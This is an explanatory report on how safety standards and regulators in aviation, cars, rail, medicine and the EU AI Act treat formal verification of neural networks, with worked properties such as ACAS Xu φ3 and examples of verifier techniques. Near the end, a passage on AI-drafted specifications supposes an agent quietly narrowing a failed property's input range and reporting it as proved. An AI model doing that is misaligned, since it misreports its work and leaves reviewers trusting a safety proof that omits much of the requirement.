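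The FAA and Collins Aerospace have agreed on a means of compliance for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network would replace an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose this function partly because a wrong recommendation would do little harm, and it has a DAL of D. The company submitted a description of the network and its ODD, an account of the training data and process, and test results. The FAA approved the means of compliance in an Issue Paper, its document for settling novel questions in a particular project. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agreement can apply to several categories of equipment. The evidence they list does not include a formal proof, which is unsurprising at DAL D.

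### The draft aviation standard

The joint EUROCAE and SAE committee began work on machine learning in 2019. Its main standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is still a draft. The committee's presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target publication date of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, which may explain some of the delay.

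When it is ready, the standard should do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), on hardware for running neural networks in aircraft, says that people in the field expect the standard to become a recognised means of compliance. But Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will recognise it only if it remains usable for both aircraft and air traffic management, covers machine learning from end to end and reflects experience from many real projects. The FAA would prefer the standard to focus more on the finished model and less on the development process.

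The first issue will cover only models that are trained by supervised learning and do not change in service, and only up to DAL C. An applicant whose hazard assessment produces level A or B won't be able to use it, and the committee has not agreed on guidance for those levels. The committee plans a second issue on further techniques, including reinforcement learning, but EUROCAE doesn't expect to publish even a preliminary report on that subject before June 2027.

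This scope is awkward for formal verification because proofs are most valuable for functions whose failure could kill people, and those are mostly at levels A and B. At level C the standard may still give proofs the large role that Kirov expects, but the committee's presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Measured error rates fit that description more easily than proofs do.

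Human factors and information security are also outside the first issue. EUROCAE lists separate reports on both, which are still drafts.

### Cars

Car makers have to combine several standards because a neural network can cause an accident in more than one way. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers faults in electronics and software. It grades hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D, its equivalent of the DAL, by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. The standard recommends formal verification for software units at the two highest grades, alongside reviews, static analysis and testing. It also determines how much confidence a software tool needs, based on whether a faulty tool could cause or miss an error and how likely somebody is to notice.

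A network can also work as designed and still fail to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. ISO 21448 covers such hazards, which come from the limits of a function rather than from a fault. Developers look for scenarios in which the function performs badly and try to reduce the number of dangerous scenarios nobody has thought of. They set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. The standard's options for reducing risk include handing control back to the driver.

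ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to AI. Developers who follow it must derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage the data and build an argument that the component is safe enough. The specification also covers confidence in the tools used to develop AI. Developers still have to choose the evidence and explain why it is sufficient.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, and lists many topics the argument should address. It does not set a pass mark. A safety case could include a proof about a neural network without special permission, which is an advantage over the aviation rules. An assessor could also accept a case that contained no proofs.

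### Industrial machinery, rail and medicine

IEC 61508 is the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, and several industries have based their own standards on it. It has four safety integrity levels, or SILs, with SIL 4 the strictest. It recommends formal proof for software verification at SIL 2 and SIL 3 and highly recommends it at SIL 4. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults in a running system at SIL 2 and above, but this advice doesn't cover whether a trained network may carry out a safety function.

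ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, tries to fill that gap. It sorts AI technology into three classes, depending on whether developers can use existing functional safety standards, need additional methods, or have no known methods that are sufficient. A small network with a clear specification is less likely to fall into the last class than a large vision model. But nobody can claim compliance with a technical report, because it contains only guidance and no requirements.

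The ISO/IEC 22440 documents are meant to go further. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), a set of workshop slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, lists 22440 as a draft and points to an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The appendix may not help much with neural network verifiers, because "AI tools" usually means tools that contain AI, such as coding assistants, while a verifier is usually an ordinary program that analyses AI.

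Rail has used formal proof for longer than most industries. For the automatic train control on line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998, engineers used the B method, in which they develop a program together with proofs that it meets its specification. As at Airbus, the proofs covered programs that people had written from requirements. EN 50128, the European railway software standard that EN 50716 replaced in 2023, highly recommends formal proof at SIL 3 and SIL 4 but has no equivalent recommendation for trained networks.

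Medical device standards are less specific about methods. IEC 62304 defines three safety classes for software and sets out the development activities for each, but the manufacturer chooses the verification techniques. Under ISO 14971, which covers risk management, the manufacturer also decides what level of risk is acceptable and must defend that decision. A manufacturer could offer a formal proof as evidence that it has controlled a risk, but it could not be sure how much weight a reviewer would give the proof.

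### A standard about formal methods for neural networks

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the exception among these documents because formal methods for neural networks are its whole subject. It describes how to use them to assess robustness, and it groups the questions an engineer can ask into four properties:

- Stability: does the output stay the same, or close enough, for every input in a given region?
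- Sensitivity: how much can the output change as the inputs vary within the region?
- Relevance: how much does each input contribute to the output, and does this make sense to an expert?
- Reachability: can a system controlled by the network get into a particular state, such as a collision?

The standard also describes the main families of methods, including solvers, which search for an input that violates the property, and abstract interpretation, which calculates a range that is certain to contain every possible output.

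An applicant could use all this to write a verification plan in terms other engineers would recognise. EASA's LM-12 corresponds closely to stability, and the collision-avoidance problem is partly one of reachability. However, the applicant has to choose the region and the permitted change in the output, and almost any network will look stable if the region is very small. The standard also doesn't specify how much credit an aviation authority should give the result, since it applies to every industry and isn't tied to DALs or SILs.

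### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include the safety components of many regulated products.

Article 9 requires a risk management system throughout an AI system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds suited to the system's purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use, and can achieve robustness through measures such as backup or fail-safe plans. Neither article mentions formal proof or sets a numerical threshold. Article 14 covers human oversight.

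An aircraft manufacturer doesn't apply these articles directly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139, so that future aviation rules on AI safety components must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 for this purpose. The manufacturer will therefore show compliance to EASA under aviation law, so how EASA translates words such as "appropriate" will matter a great deal. Waller's presentation in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows part of that translation by linking EASA's ethics objectives to Articles 9, 10, 13 and 14 of the Act. The Act has similar arrangements for cars and trains but, as adopted in 2024, applied directly to high-risk medical devices.

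For products under the Act itself, harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, explain that the provider still has the legal duty, but the burden of evidence shifts. The provider can point to a shared method instead of defending every detail of its own.

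*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025), written while that work was still in progress, is an attempt to work out what checks the Act implies. It groups the Act's demands into eleven requirements and gives methods for verifying each. For robustness and safety, these include stress tests, detection of changes in the data, deliberate fault injection, attacks by a test team and a fallback to a human. It classifies every method as either a "control" (an organisational safeguard) or a "test" (an empirical evaluation), and a mathematical proof is neither. The paper describes its mapping as not exhaustive, so it doesn't rule out proofs, but it does suggest that people who think about compliance with the Act are not expecting any.

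The AI Act's high-risk requirements were delayed partly because the standards were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would amend both the AI Act and the basic aviation regulation. The final version came into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The high-risk requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The effect on aviation is mostly indirect. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried ED-324 would be too late to support its rulemaking, and the new dates may ease that pressure.

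### How the documents compare

The table compares the documents on the points that affect whether a proof is accepted as evidence of compliance. It leaves out NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03, which EASA may still change.

| Document | Formal methods | Properties | What counts as enough | Qualifying a verifier | Handoff to a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Named as an example for robustness and for checking the converted model | Generalisation, stability, robustness | Applicant sets the levels | No criteria specific to neural network verifiers | Covered by human-factors objectives |
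| ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | Role not yet settled | Performance and other requirements from the system level | Depends on system requirements and DAL | Not covered in the committee's 2025 presentation | Outside the first issue |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | The whole subject | Stability, sensitivity, relevance, reachability | User chooses | No scheme | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Not named | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | "Appropriate" levels; provider sets test thresholds | Not covered | Backup plans; oversight in Article 14 |
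| ISO 26262 (cars) | Recommended for conventional software at ASIL C and D | Agreement with software requirements | ASIL determines the recommended methods | General method for all tools | Driver's ability to control the hazard affects the ASIL |
| ISO 21448 (cars) | Mainly scenario analysis and testing | Acceptable risk from a function's limits | Developer sets and justifies criteria | Left to other standards | A possible way to reduce risk |
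| ISO/PAS 8800 (cars) | Developer chooses the evidence | Safety requirements for the AI component | Developer argues that the evidence is sufficient | General guidance on AI development tools | Mostly left to the vehicle's design |
| UL 4600 (driverless vehicles) | Developer chooses the evidence | Claims in the safety case | No pass mark | General provisions for tools | Assumes no supervising driver |
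| IEC 61508 (industry) | Recommended for conventional software, most strongly at SIL 4 | Agreement with the specification | SIL determines the recommended methods | General classes of tools | Part of the hazard analysis |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 and draft 22440 | Guidance so far | Several, including robustness and transparency | No fixed level in TR 5469 | Draft appendix on AI tools | Level of automation treated as a risk factor |
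| EN 50128 and EN 50716 (rail) | Long-standing role for conventional software | Agreement with the specification | SIL determines the recommended methods | General classes of tools | Left to the system level |
| IEC 62304 (medical) | Manufacturer chooses the method | Agreement with software requirements | Manufacturer sets acceptance criteria | No criteria specific to verifiers | Left to usability standards |

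Formal proof has its clearest role in standards for conventional software, where detailed specifications are available. The documents about neural networks name properties suitable for proof, but don't specify which tests or other evidence a successful proof would replace.

None of the documents specifies how large a disturbance a network must withstand, or what share of the operational design domain (ODD) a set of proofs must cover. DO-178C has coverage criteria that determine when an applicant can stop testing, but there are no comparable criteria for neural networks.

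The general rules on qualifying tools, which apply to verifiers, are reasonable. Under EASA's version, a tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently checks its output, but an organisation that relies on unchecked output should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Testing can't fully check a verifier's output, because its claims cover infinitely many inputs, so the applicant would have to qualify the verifier or check each proof another way. The documents don't explain what evidence would qualify a verifier that reasons about thousands of neurons with rounded arithmetic.

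The documents give handoff to a human more attention than the other gaps, but treat it separately from verification. EASA, for example, insists that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks about alerts, training and recovery. The system should alert someone when its inputs fall outside those a proof covers, but none of the documents appears to require the applicant to connect the handoff to the limits of the proof.

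### Why the writers leave the method open

The main argument for leaving thresholds out of general standards, made by Bisconti and Galisai, is that AI is usually one component of a larger system, and the acceptable error depends on that system. A miss rate tolerable in a content filter could be dangerous in a tool that helps doctors diagnose patients. They want general standards to define types of tests and evidence, and separate standards for each sector to set the thresholds. They also point out that methods for evaluating AI are immature, so different laboratories may get different results from the same test.

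A poor numerical threshold can also be worse than none, because it gives people a reason to stop looking for other problems. Suppose that in 2020 an authority had required image networks to withstand a change of 1/255 in every pixel, a common figure in research. Manufacturers would have spent their money on proving that property and might have neglected rain, glare and dirty lenses.

This defence works well for the AI Act and ISO/IEC 24029-2, which apply to every sector. It is less convincing for aviation, where the sector's own documents also leave the levels to the applicant. EASA could reasonably reply that a cruise-altitude adviser and a runway detector need different levels. But without setting one threshold for everything, it could still publish worked examples for common types of function, or say which tests an applicant may omit after proving a given property.

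For now, applicants have to work out many of the requirements themselves. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes a project trying to follow ED-324 before it is published. The engineers had to develop their own robustness and stability requirements. They also added confidence intervals to their performance thresholds and checked them by bootstrapping, or repeatedly resampling the data to see how much a measured result varies. They thought a formally defined safety profile for describing networks was promising, but its practical value depends on qualified tools to import and export the models and generate code from them. If the final standard differs from the draft, some of this work may need to change.

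The applicant also bears the risk that an authority will reject its choices late in the project. EASA recommends early technical discussions to avoid this, which should help, but they are non-binding and so can't guarantee credit for a proof. A company that sells in both Europe and the United States may have to persuade two authorities with different priorities. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicated certification could raise costs enough to keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether. This is an industry view, and manufacturers want simpler approval, but the concern is plausible for functions such as a cruise-altitude adviser, where a neural network offers only a modest benefit.

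They suggest that the authorities publish more detailed Issue Papers and Certification Review Items for common uses of AI until the standards are finished. A published decision about a proof would be especially useful because it would show the next applicant which property the authority accepted, over what range of inputs, and what other evidence it required.

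## Turning a safety requirement into a property that can be proved

Until authorities publish such decisions, applicants have to choose their own properties and defend them. An engineer should be able to trace each property back to a hazard, which is difficult because every step from the hazard to the formula loses some of the original meaning.

### From a hazard to a formula

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives ten properties for prototype ACAS Xu networks, φ1 to φ10, with exact numerical bounds. The paper starts from the properties, so steps 1 to 3 below reconstruct how an applicant could arrive at φ3.

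1. Hazard: the safety assessment identifies the event to prevent, which here is a collision with another aircraft in flight.
2. System requirement: the complete system must turn the aircraft early enough to avoid an intruder on a collision course.
3. Requirement on the machine learning constituent: the networks must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft.
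4. Input region: engineers use the parameters of the operational design domain (ODD) to turn "directly ahead" and "towards" into numbers. In φ3, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of the nose. Its heading relative to the aircraft's own is at least 3.10 radians (177.6 degrees). The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.
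5. Formal property: for every input in that region, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The lowest score marks the best advisory in these networks, whereas in HCAS the highest does.
6. Review: engineers who understand collision avoidance check that the formula still expresses the requirement and that a good network could satisfy it.

If f_a(x) is the score of advisory a, and COC stands for "clear of conflict", φ3 becomes:

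for all x in X, some other advisory a has f_a(x) < f_COC(x)

The system requirement is to avoid a collision, but φ3 covers only a single advisory. The aircraft in φ3 approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet within 0.93 seconds. A "strong" advisory calls for a turn of 3 degrees per second, which would move the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways before they met, even if it responded instantly. A network could therefore satisfy φ3 and still warn the pilot far too late. An applicant would also need properties at longer distances, and its engineers would have to decide where an alert becomes necessary.

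Property φ3 covers only encounters at speeds of at least 581 and 569 knots, close to the real system's 600-knot limit. It also leaves out half of the nearly head-on headings. Katz and colleagues measure angles from −π to π, so a heading directly opposite the aircraft's own can be written as either π or −π. The condition "at least 3.10" includes intruders whose heading is up to 2.4 degrees to one side of exactly opposite, but excludes those on the other side, whose headings are near −3.14. This omission hardly matters in a test of a solver, but in a safety file it would leave half of the written requirement unproved.

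The region also fills only about one forty-millionth of the input space, as defined by the widest ranges that Katz and colleagues use in their other properties. Volume is a crude measure because some encounters are far more dangerous than others, but an applicant would still need many such regions.

Some limits in the ODD, such as the requirement that every aircraft broadcast its position, don't correspond to any network input, so engineers must ensure by other means that they hold. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) sets out processes and formal notations for specifying the operational domain and, separately, the ODD of the machine learning constituent.

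Katz and colleagues applied φ3 to 42 of the 45 networks. They left out the three for encounters in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft would remain vertically separated for at least 60 seconds, presumably because "clear of conflict" can be good advice in those cases. VNN-COMP dropped this exception, and MathWorks follows the competition by checking φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks. A violation of φ3 on one of those three networks might therefore be correct behaviour.

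A failed proof can reveal a mistake in the property. Property φ2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of 36 networks but report that this was later judged acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. That bias explains why "clear of conflict" might not score best, but it is less clear why it should score worst. In a certification project, the reviewers would have to record their reasons for accepting the violations and replace φ2 with a property that describes the behaviour they want.

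### Kinds of property and what they leave unproved

The table compares five common kinds of property. X is the input region, f is the network, and ε and δ are tolerances that the applicant must justify.

| Kind | Formula | Hazard it addresses | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a reference g | For all x in X, f(x) is within ε of g(x) | The network departs from a trusted table or physical model | Whether the reference is correct |
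| Monotonicity | If x′ has more wear than x and is otherwise equal, f(x′) ≤ f(x) | A more worn part gets a longer estimated life | Whether either estimate is accurate |
| Bounded output | For all x in X, l ≤ f(x) ≤ u | An extreme command or estimate | Whether a value inside the limits is right |
| Stability | If every input of x′ is within δ of x, f(x′) is within ε of f(x) | Sensor noise causes a large change in the output | Whether f(x) was right to begin with |
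| Closed-loop safety | If s₀ is in S and sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, f(sₜ)), then sₜ is not in U for any t ≤ T | The accident itself, such as a collision | Whether F describes the real system, and what happens after time T |

In the last row, s is the state of the whole system, S is the set of starting states, U is the set of unsafe states, and F is a model of how the state changes after each network output.

**Agreement with a reference** is probably the most useful of these when a good reference exists, because one property can replace a long list. It also limits the error on inputs outside the training data. Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a Collins method for bounding that error formally rather than statistically.

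A table doesn't define the correct answer between its grid points, so engineers have to decide how to get one. They could use the nearest entry or interpolate between several. Katz and colleagues note that a network's continuous output can sometimes make it perform better than the table. A property that requires strict agreement with the table would count those improvements as errors.

Engineers may not know how much more distance a heavier aircraft needs to stop, but they know that extra weight should not shorten the distance. This requirement is an example of **monotonicity**. Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* uses a network that estimates braking distance as its running example. A "surrogate" is a network that approximates a slower or larger model. Monotonicity is a "hypersafety" property, meaning one that compares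 two or more runs of the network, in this case f(x) and f(x′). It is harder to prove because the verifier has to analyze two copies of the network at once.

Developers can also build monotonicity into the network. MathWorks' *Building Confidence in AI with Constrained Deep Learning* describes network designs that can only produce an increasing or decreasing output, including one whose estimate of remaining life always falls. The trained model then needs no separate proof of monotonicity, although the design might make it less accurate.

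A bounded-output property is simple to state, but its connection to a hazard can be weak. Under φ1, the score for "clear of conflict" must not exceed 1,500 when the intruder is distant and slow. The score has no direct physical meaning, so an applicant would have to explain why 1,500 matters. A limit on a steering angle or a dose of medicine is easier to justify.

**Stability** can be local, covering inputs near one chosen point, or global, covering every pair of nearby inputs. Katz and colleagues tested local stability at five points and concluded that engineers will need to set the acceptable disturbance separately for each point. They could prove the global version only for small networks.

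The permitted change in output doesn't have to be the same in both directions. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) defines a lower limit l(x) and an upper limit u(x) on the output for each input x, and considers inputs that differ from x by up to 5%. The verifier calculates how far the output could go beyond either limit. The property holds if the largest possible excess is zero or less. With separate limits, engineers could allow a braking-distance estimate to rise by more than it may fall, since an underestimate is more dangerous.

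**Closed-loop safety** comes closest to the original hazard because it follows the system over time. Katz and colleagues left it for future work, suggesting that their method be combined with an earlier analysis of the ACAS X table to verify that following the networks' advice avoids collisions. Such a proof needs assumptions about how quickly pilots respond and how intruders manoeuvre, and its usefulness depends on how realistic those assumptions are.

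Engineers can sometimes avoid a full safety proof by comparing the new system with one they already trust. In a thesis on robotic software, Attala replaces a conventional controller in a Segway robot with a neural network and proves that the robot's behaviour differs from the original by at most a constant ε. If the original robot always stayed more than ε away from an unsafe state, the new one would remain safe too.

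### ForMuLA, a trial on an aircraft maintenance network

ForMuLA, a joint project of EASA and Collins Aerospace, is the most direct attempt so far to connect such properties to certification objectives. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises the project's April 2023 report. The test case was a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate, so a mistake has less immediate consequences than wrong advice to a pilot would.

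The network's input is a time series of measurements from sensors that monitor the bearing. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), the three versions in Collins's VNN-COMP benchmark have between 5,500 and 28,000 neurons, far more than an ACAS Xu network.

The benchmark has three types of property:

- For stability, which the competition calls robustness, between 2 and 16 inputs change by between 5% and 40%, and the estimate must not change too much.
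- For monotonicity, inputs shift by between 5% and 20% in a direction that should make the estimate rise or fall.
- "If-then" properties require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

A 40% disturbance is much larger than ordinary sensor noise, and the spread of values probably serves to create problems of varying difficulty.

*Benchmark* (Kirov and Rollini, 2024) describes stability and monotonicity as "non-functional requirements", meaning that they constrain the estimator's behaviour without defining the correct estimate. A network that always predicted 500 hours would be stable and would satisfy monotonicity as defined in the table above. The if-then properties could detect this failure, but only if engineers knew enough about bearings to set useful ranges.

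EASA concludes in its summary that, for a set of key objectives in the concept paper (Issue 02), formal methods can help to assess stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. Monotonicity and the if-then properties fit best under intended behaviour. In its announcement of the report, EASA describes a narrower target, the objectives on the stability of the learning algorithm and of the trained model. The properties in the trial mainly help with the trained model. The project also used statistical methods to assess data quality.

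Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) give a more technical account of work on the estimator in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*. They wanted properties that hold for all inputs, but reduced each one to a set of local properties around points in the test data. They then combined abstract interpretation, which can prove a property, with simulation, which searches for an input that violates it. Cases that neither method settles remain open. They report that their numerical results confirm that the approach is applicable.

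Reducing the requirement to local properties is the main weakness for certification, because EASA wants stability throughout the ODD. Kirov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out how much this approximation could miss, and they leave both experiments and mathematical bounds to future work.

EASA's summary also warns that the tools need further development, especially to handle larger networks and networks with many inputs. The report deliberately doesn't recommend particular methods or tools. An applicant can use ForMuLA to show that EASA has taken formal methods seriously, but the report does not set out steps that lead to approval. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) cite it as a concrete example to support using formal methods for compliance, both in managing the learning process and in verifying the model that will run in service.

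The findings fed into MLEAP, a larger research project that EASA began in 2022 with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. EASA lists three aviation uses for the project: speech-to-text for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones, and visual inspection during maintenance. Speech and images are much harder to specify than bearing measurements.

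### Why perception is the hard case

An engineer can describe the input region for φ3 with a few numerical limits. For a network that detects pedestrians, the region should contain every camera image with a pedestrian in it. A formula that reliably identified those images could replace the network, but nobody knows how to write one, because clothing, posture, distance and lighting all affect the pixels.

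Runways have the same problem, even though they are standardised and have known dimensions. An airport's records give the runway's exact position, but the pixels in an image of it also depend on the aircraft's position, the camera, the weather and anything covering the markings.

Engineers therefore start from labelled images. One benchmark in the 2022 competition, from engineers at the car maker Changan, uses networks that mark which parts of a small image belong to a car. The network must classify more than 1,314 of 1,457 pixels correctly after tiny changes to the image, where "correctly" means matching a mask that a model produced. Even if that mask is accurate, a network could satisfy the property while getting 142 pixels wrong, and those pixels could all be together over something important.

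**Local robustness** is the usual substitute for a definition of the object. An engineer takes an image labelled "pedestrian" and requires the label to stay the same when each pixel changes by up to, say, 1/255 of its range. This can provide evidence about how the component handles slight sensor noise or tampering. But when a pedestrian takes one step, many pixels change by much more, so the requirement usually doesn't cover the next video frame.

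**Image models** describe more realistic changes. Instead of letting every pixel vary independently, engineers write a function T(x, p) that produces a new image from an original image x and a few parameters p. The property is then:

for all p in P, the network gives T(x, p) the same label as x

The parameters might represent brightness, rotation or camera position. One benchmark from the 2022 competition varies "bias fields", which are smooth changes in brightness across an image. Its networks classify 32 × 32 colour images with 3,072 pixel values, but the bias field has only 16 parameters. The VeriNet team added layers in front of each network to calculate the changed image from those 16 numbers. An ordinary verifier could then treat the added layers and the original network as one network.

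The same idea works for geometric changes, although rotation and camera movement are usually harder to represent with simple layers. MetaRoom, the indoor-camera benchmark, shows how small the camera movements covered by a proof can be. A proof also covers only the changes T can produce. If T moves the camera through a fixed scene, the proof doesn't cover a child running out from behind a parked car.

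Cofer suggests describing the operating conditions in terms of the scene, which would be more useful than describing them in pixel values. Engineers would define scenarios in a scripting language, generate images from them and measure whether the training data covers enough scenarios. He proposes this as a way to assess data, though, and a proof about the generated images would still depend on how closely they resemble real ones.

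**Properties on the controller** avoid the image altogether. Suppose a camera estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline, and at each step a controller corrects half of the estimated distance. If y is the true distance and n is the camera's error, then:

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − ½(yₜ + nₜ) = ½yₜ − ½nₜ

If the camera's error is never more than 1 metre, an aircraft that starts within 3 metres of the centreline will be within 2 metres after one step and 1.5 metres after two, and it will never be more than 3 metres away. This result holds for every sequence of errors up to 1 metre. Engineers can attempt similar proofs when the controller is a neural network.

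The result also gives engineers a testable requirement for the camera system, an error of no more than 1 metre. Testing can't guarantee this for every image, so the overall argument still depends partly on statistics. The method is less suitable for detecting objects, because a controller can allow for a small error in an aircraft's position but can't correct for a pedestrian the system failed to detect.

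For measurements such as position or distance, a property on the controller seems the best of the three substitutes because it is most clearly linked to the hazard. Image models and local robustness can add evidence about how well the camera system handles particular disturbances, but none of the three fully replaces a specification of what the camera should recognise.

### Physical units and network inputs

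Engineers can introduce errors into even a well-chosen property when they translate it for the verifier. They usually write requirements in feet, degrees or seconds, but most networks take normalised inputs, which developers have shifted and scaled to similar ranges.

Suppose developers normalise distance by subtracting 20,000 feet and dividing by 60,000. The range of 1,500 to 1,800 feet in φ3 becomes roughly −0.308 to −0.303. If they later retrain the network and subtract 18,000 instead, the same normalised range corresponds to distances between −500 and −200 feet. An engineer who forgot to update the property could obtain a valid proof about encounters that cannot occur.

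The way a network scores its outputs can also change. MathWorks uses scaled networks in which the highest score, rather than the lowest, marks the best advisory, so it has to reverse the original properties. For example, the requirement that a score be at most 1,500 becomes a requirement that it be at least −1,500. If an engineer forgot to reverse φ3, the verifier would check whether "clear of conflict" was the worst advisory instead of the best.

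Normalisation also affects stability properties. Katz and colleagues use one tolerance δ for all inputs. With the scaling above, a tolerance of 0.05 would allow the distance to change by 3,000 feet. If developers divided the heading by a full circle, the same tolerance would allow it to change by 18 degrees. Engineers have no reason to expect the two sensors' errors to match this ratio, so they should set each tolerance in physical units and convert it separately to the normalised scale.

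Specification languages can make the conversion between physical units and a network's normalised values explicit. In Vehicle, an open-source language for properties of neural networks, an engineer can write the property in physical units and define the normalisation as part of the specification. Vehicle then translates both into a query for a verifier. This makes the property easier for a domain engineer to read and avoids copying converted numbers by hand. The engineer still has to supply the right constants, and the applicant must also be able to trust the translation software.

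### Using AI to draft the specification

AI systems can now write formal specifications as well as code and proofs. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) reports a project in which one researcher directed a group of AI agents for five weeks. They produced a compiler, other software and a processor design, with proofs for parts of the work. The proof assistant Lean checked the mathematical proofs, and no human reviewed them.

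Hickey still keeps a human responsible for the statements, because "a proof is only as good as the statement it proves". His process starts with an objective in ordinary language. AI agents check it for inconsistencies and omissions, then interview the human about what he wants. The answers become written requirements, with acceptance criteria fixed before implementation begins because, Hickey argues, a specification written after the code merely describes the code.

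The agents also restate each formal specification in simpler terms. Lean checks that the original specification implies the simpler version, so the simpler version may be weaker than what the agents proved but never stronger. People still have to decide whether the claim is the one the project needs.

Hickey reports that no incorrect proof entered the project's record, but the agents and the proof checker caught about 250 design errors in two weeks of the mathematical work, including mistakes in the statements themselves. This is a formal methods specialist's account of his own project, and he doesn't claim that other people would get the same results. The project didn't involve proving properties of a trained neural network.

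An AI assistant could still help with a property such as φ3 by drafting the formula and then listing concrete encounters just inside and just outside its region. A collision-avoidance engineer would probably notice that an intruder with a heading of 3.12 radians was included while its mirror image at −3.12 was not. The engineer could check these examples using only simple arithmetic, without reading the verifier's input format.

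Reviewers should also test the property on deliberately bad networks, such as one that always advises "strong left". Hickey's process includes similar tests to check that a proof would rule out a faulty design.

His rule that nobody may weaken a statement just to make a proof succeed seems especially important when AI agents do the drafting. If φ3 failed at 1,500 feet, an agent could narrow the range to 1,700–1,800 feet and report a successful proof. A reviewer who saw only the word "proved" would not know that the proof left out two-thirds of the original range.

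## Proving the property

Once engineers have a property they can justify, they use a verifier to check whether the network satisfies it. Most verifiers combine bound propagation, case splitting and constraint solving. A network with two neurons is enough to show how these methods work and why a verifier can run out of time.

### One small network, three techniques

The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It computes:

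h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ + h₂

The property to prove is that y is never more than 1.5.

**Bound propagation** computes the range of values each neuron can take, one layer at a time. Here x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of h₂. Adding the two ranges gives y ≤ 2, which is correct but too weak, so the proof fails. The bound is loose because the calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as if they could be 1 at the same time, but h₁ reaches 1 only when x₂ is 0, and h₂ reaches 1 only when x₂ is 1.

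**Case splitting** treats each combination of active and inactive neurons separately. Two ReLUs give four cases, and in each one y is a simple formula.

| x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Formula for y | Upper limit on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative or zero | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| Negative or zero | Positive | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| Negative or zero | Negative or zero | 0 | 0 |

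The output never exceeds 1, so the property holds. In the top row, the verifier has to add the two formulas before finding the maximum, so that x₂ cancels out. Maximizing each neuron separately would give 2 again.

**Constraint solving** looks for an input that breaks the property. In the top row, y > 1.5 would require 2x₁ − 1 > 1.5, so x₁ would have to be more than 1.25, which is outside the input range. The other cases also lead to contradictions, which proves the property. Kaulen and colleagues explain that each VNN-COMP specification likewise describes a counterexample, and the property holds if no input fits the description.

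A solver can also handle all the cases as one problem by giving each neuron a variable d that must be 0 or 1. If z stands for x₁ − x₂, the constraints for h₁ are:

h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ z, h₁ ≤ d, h₁ ≤ z + 1 − d

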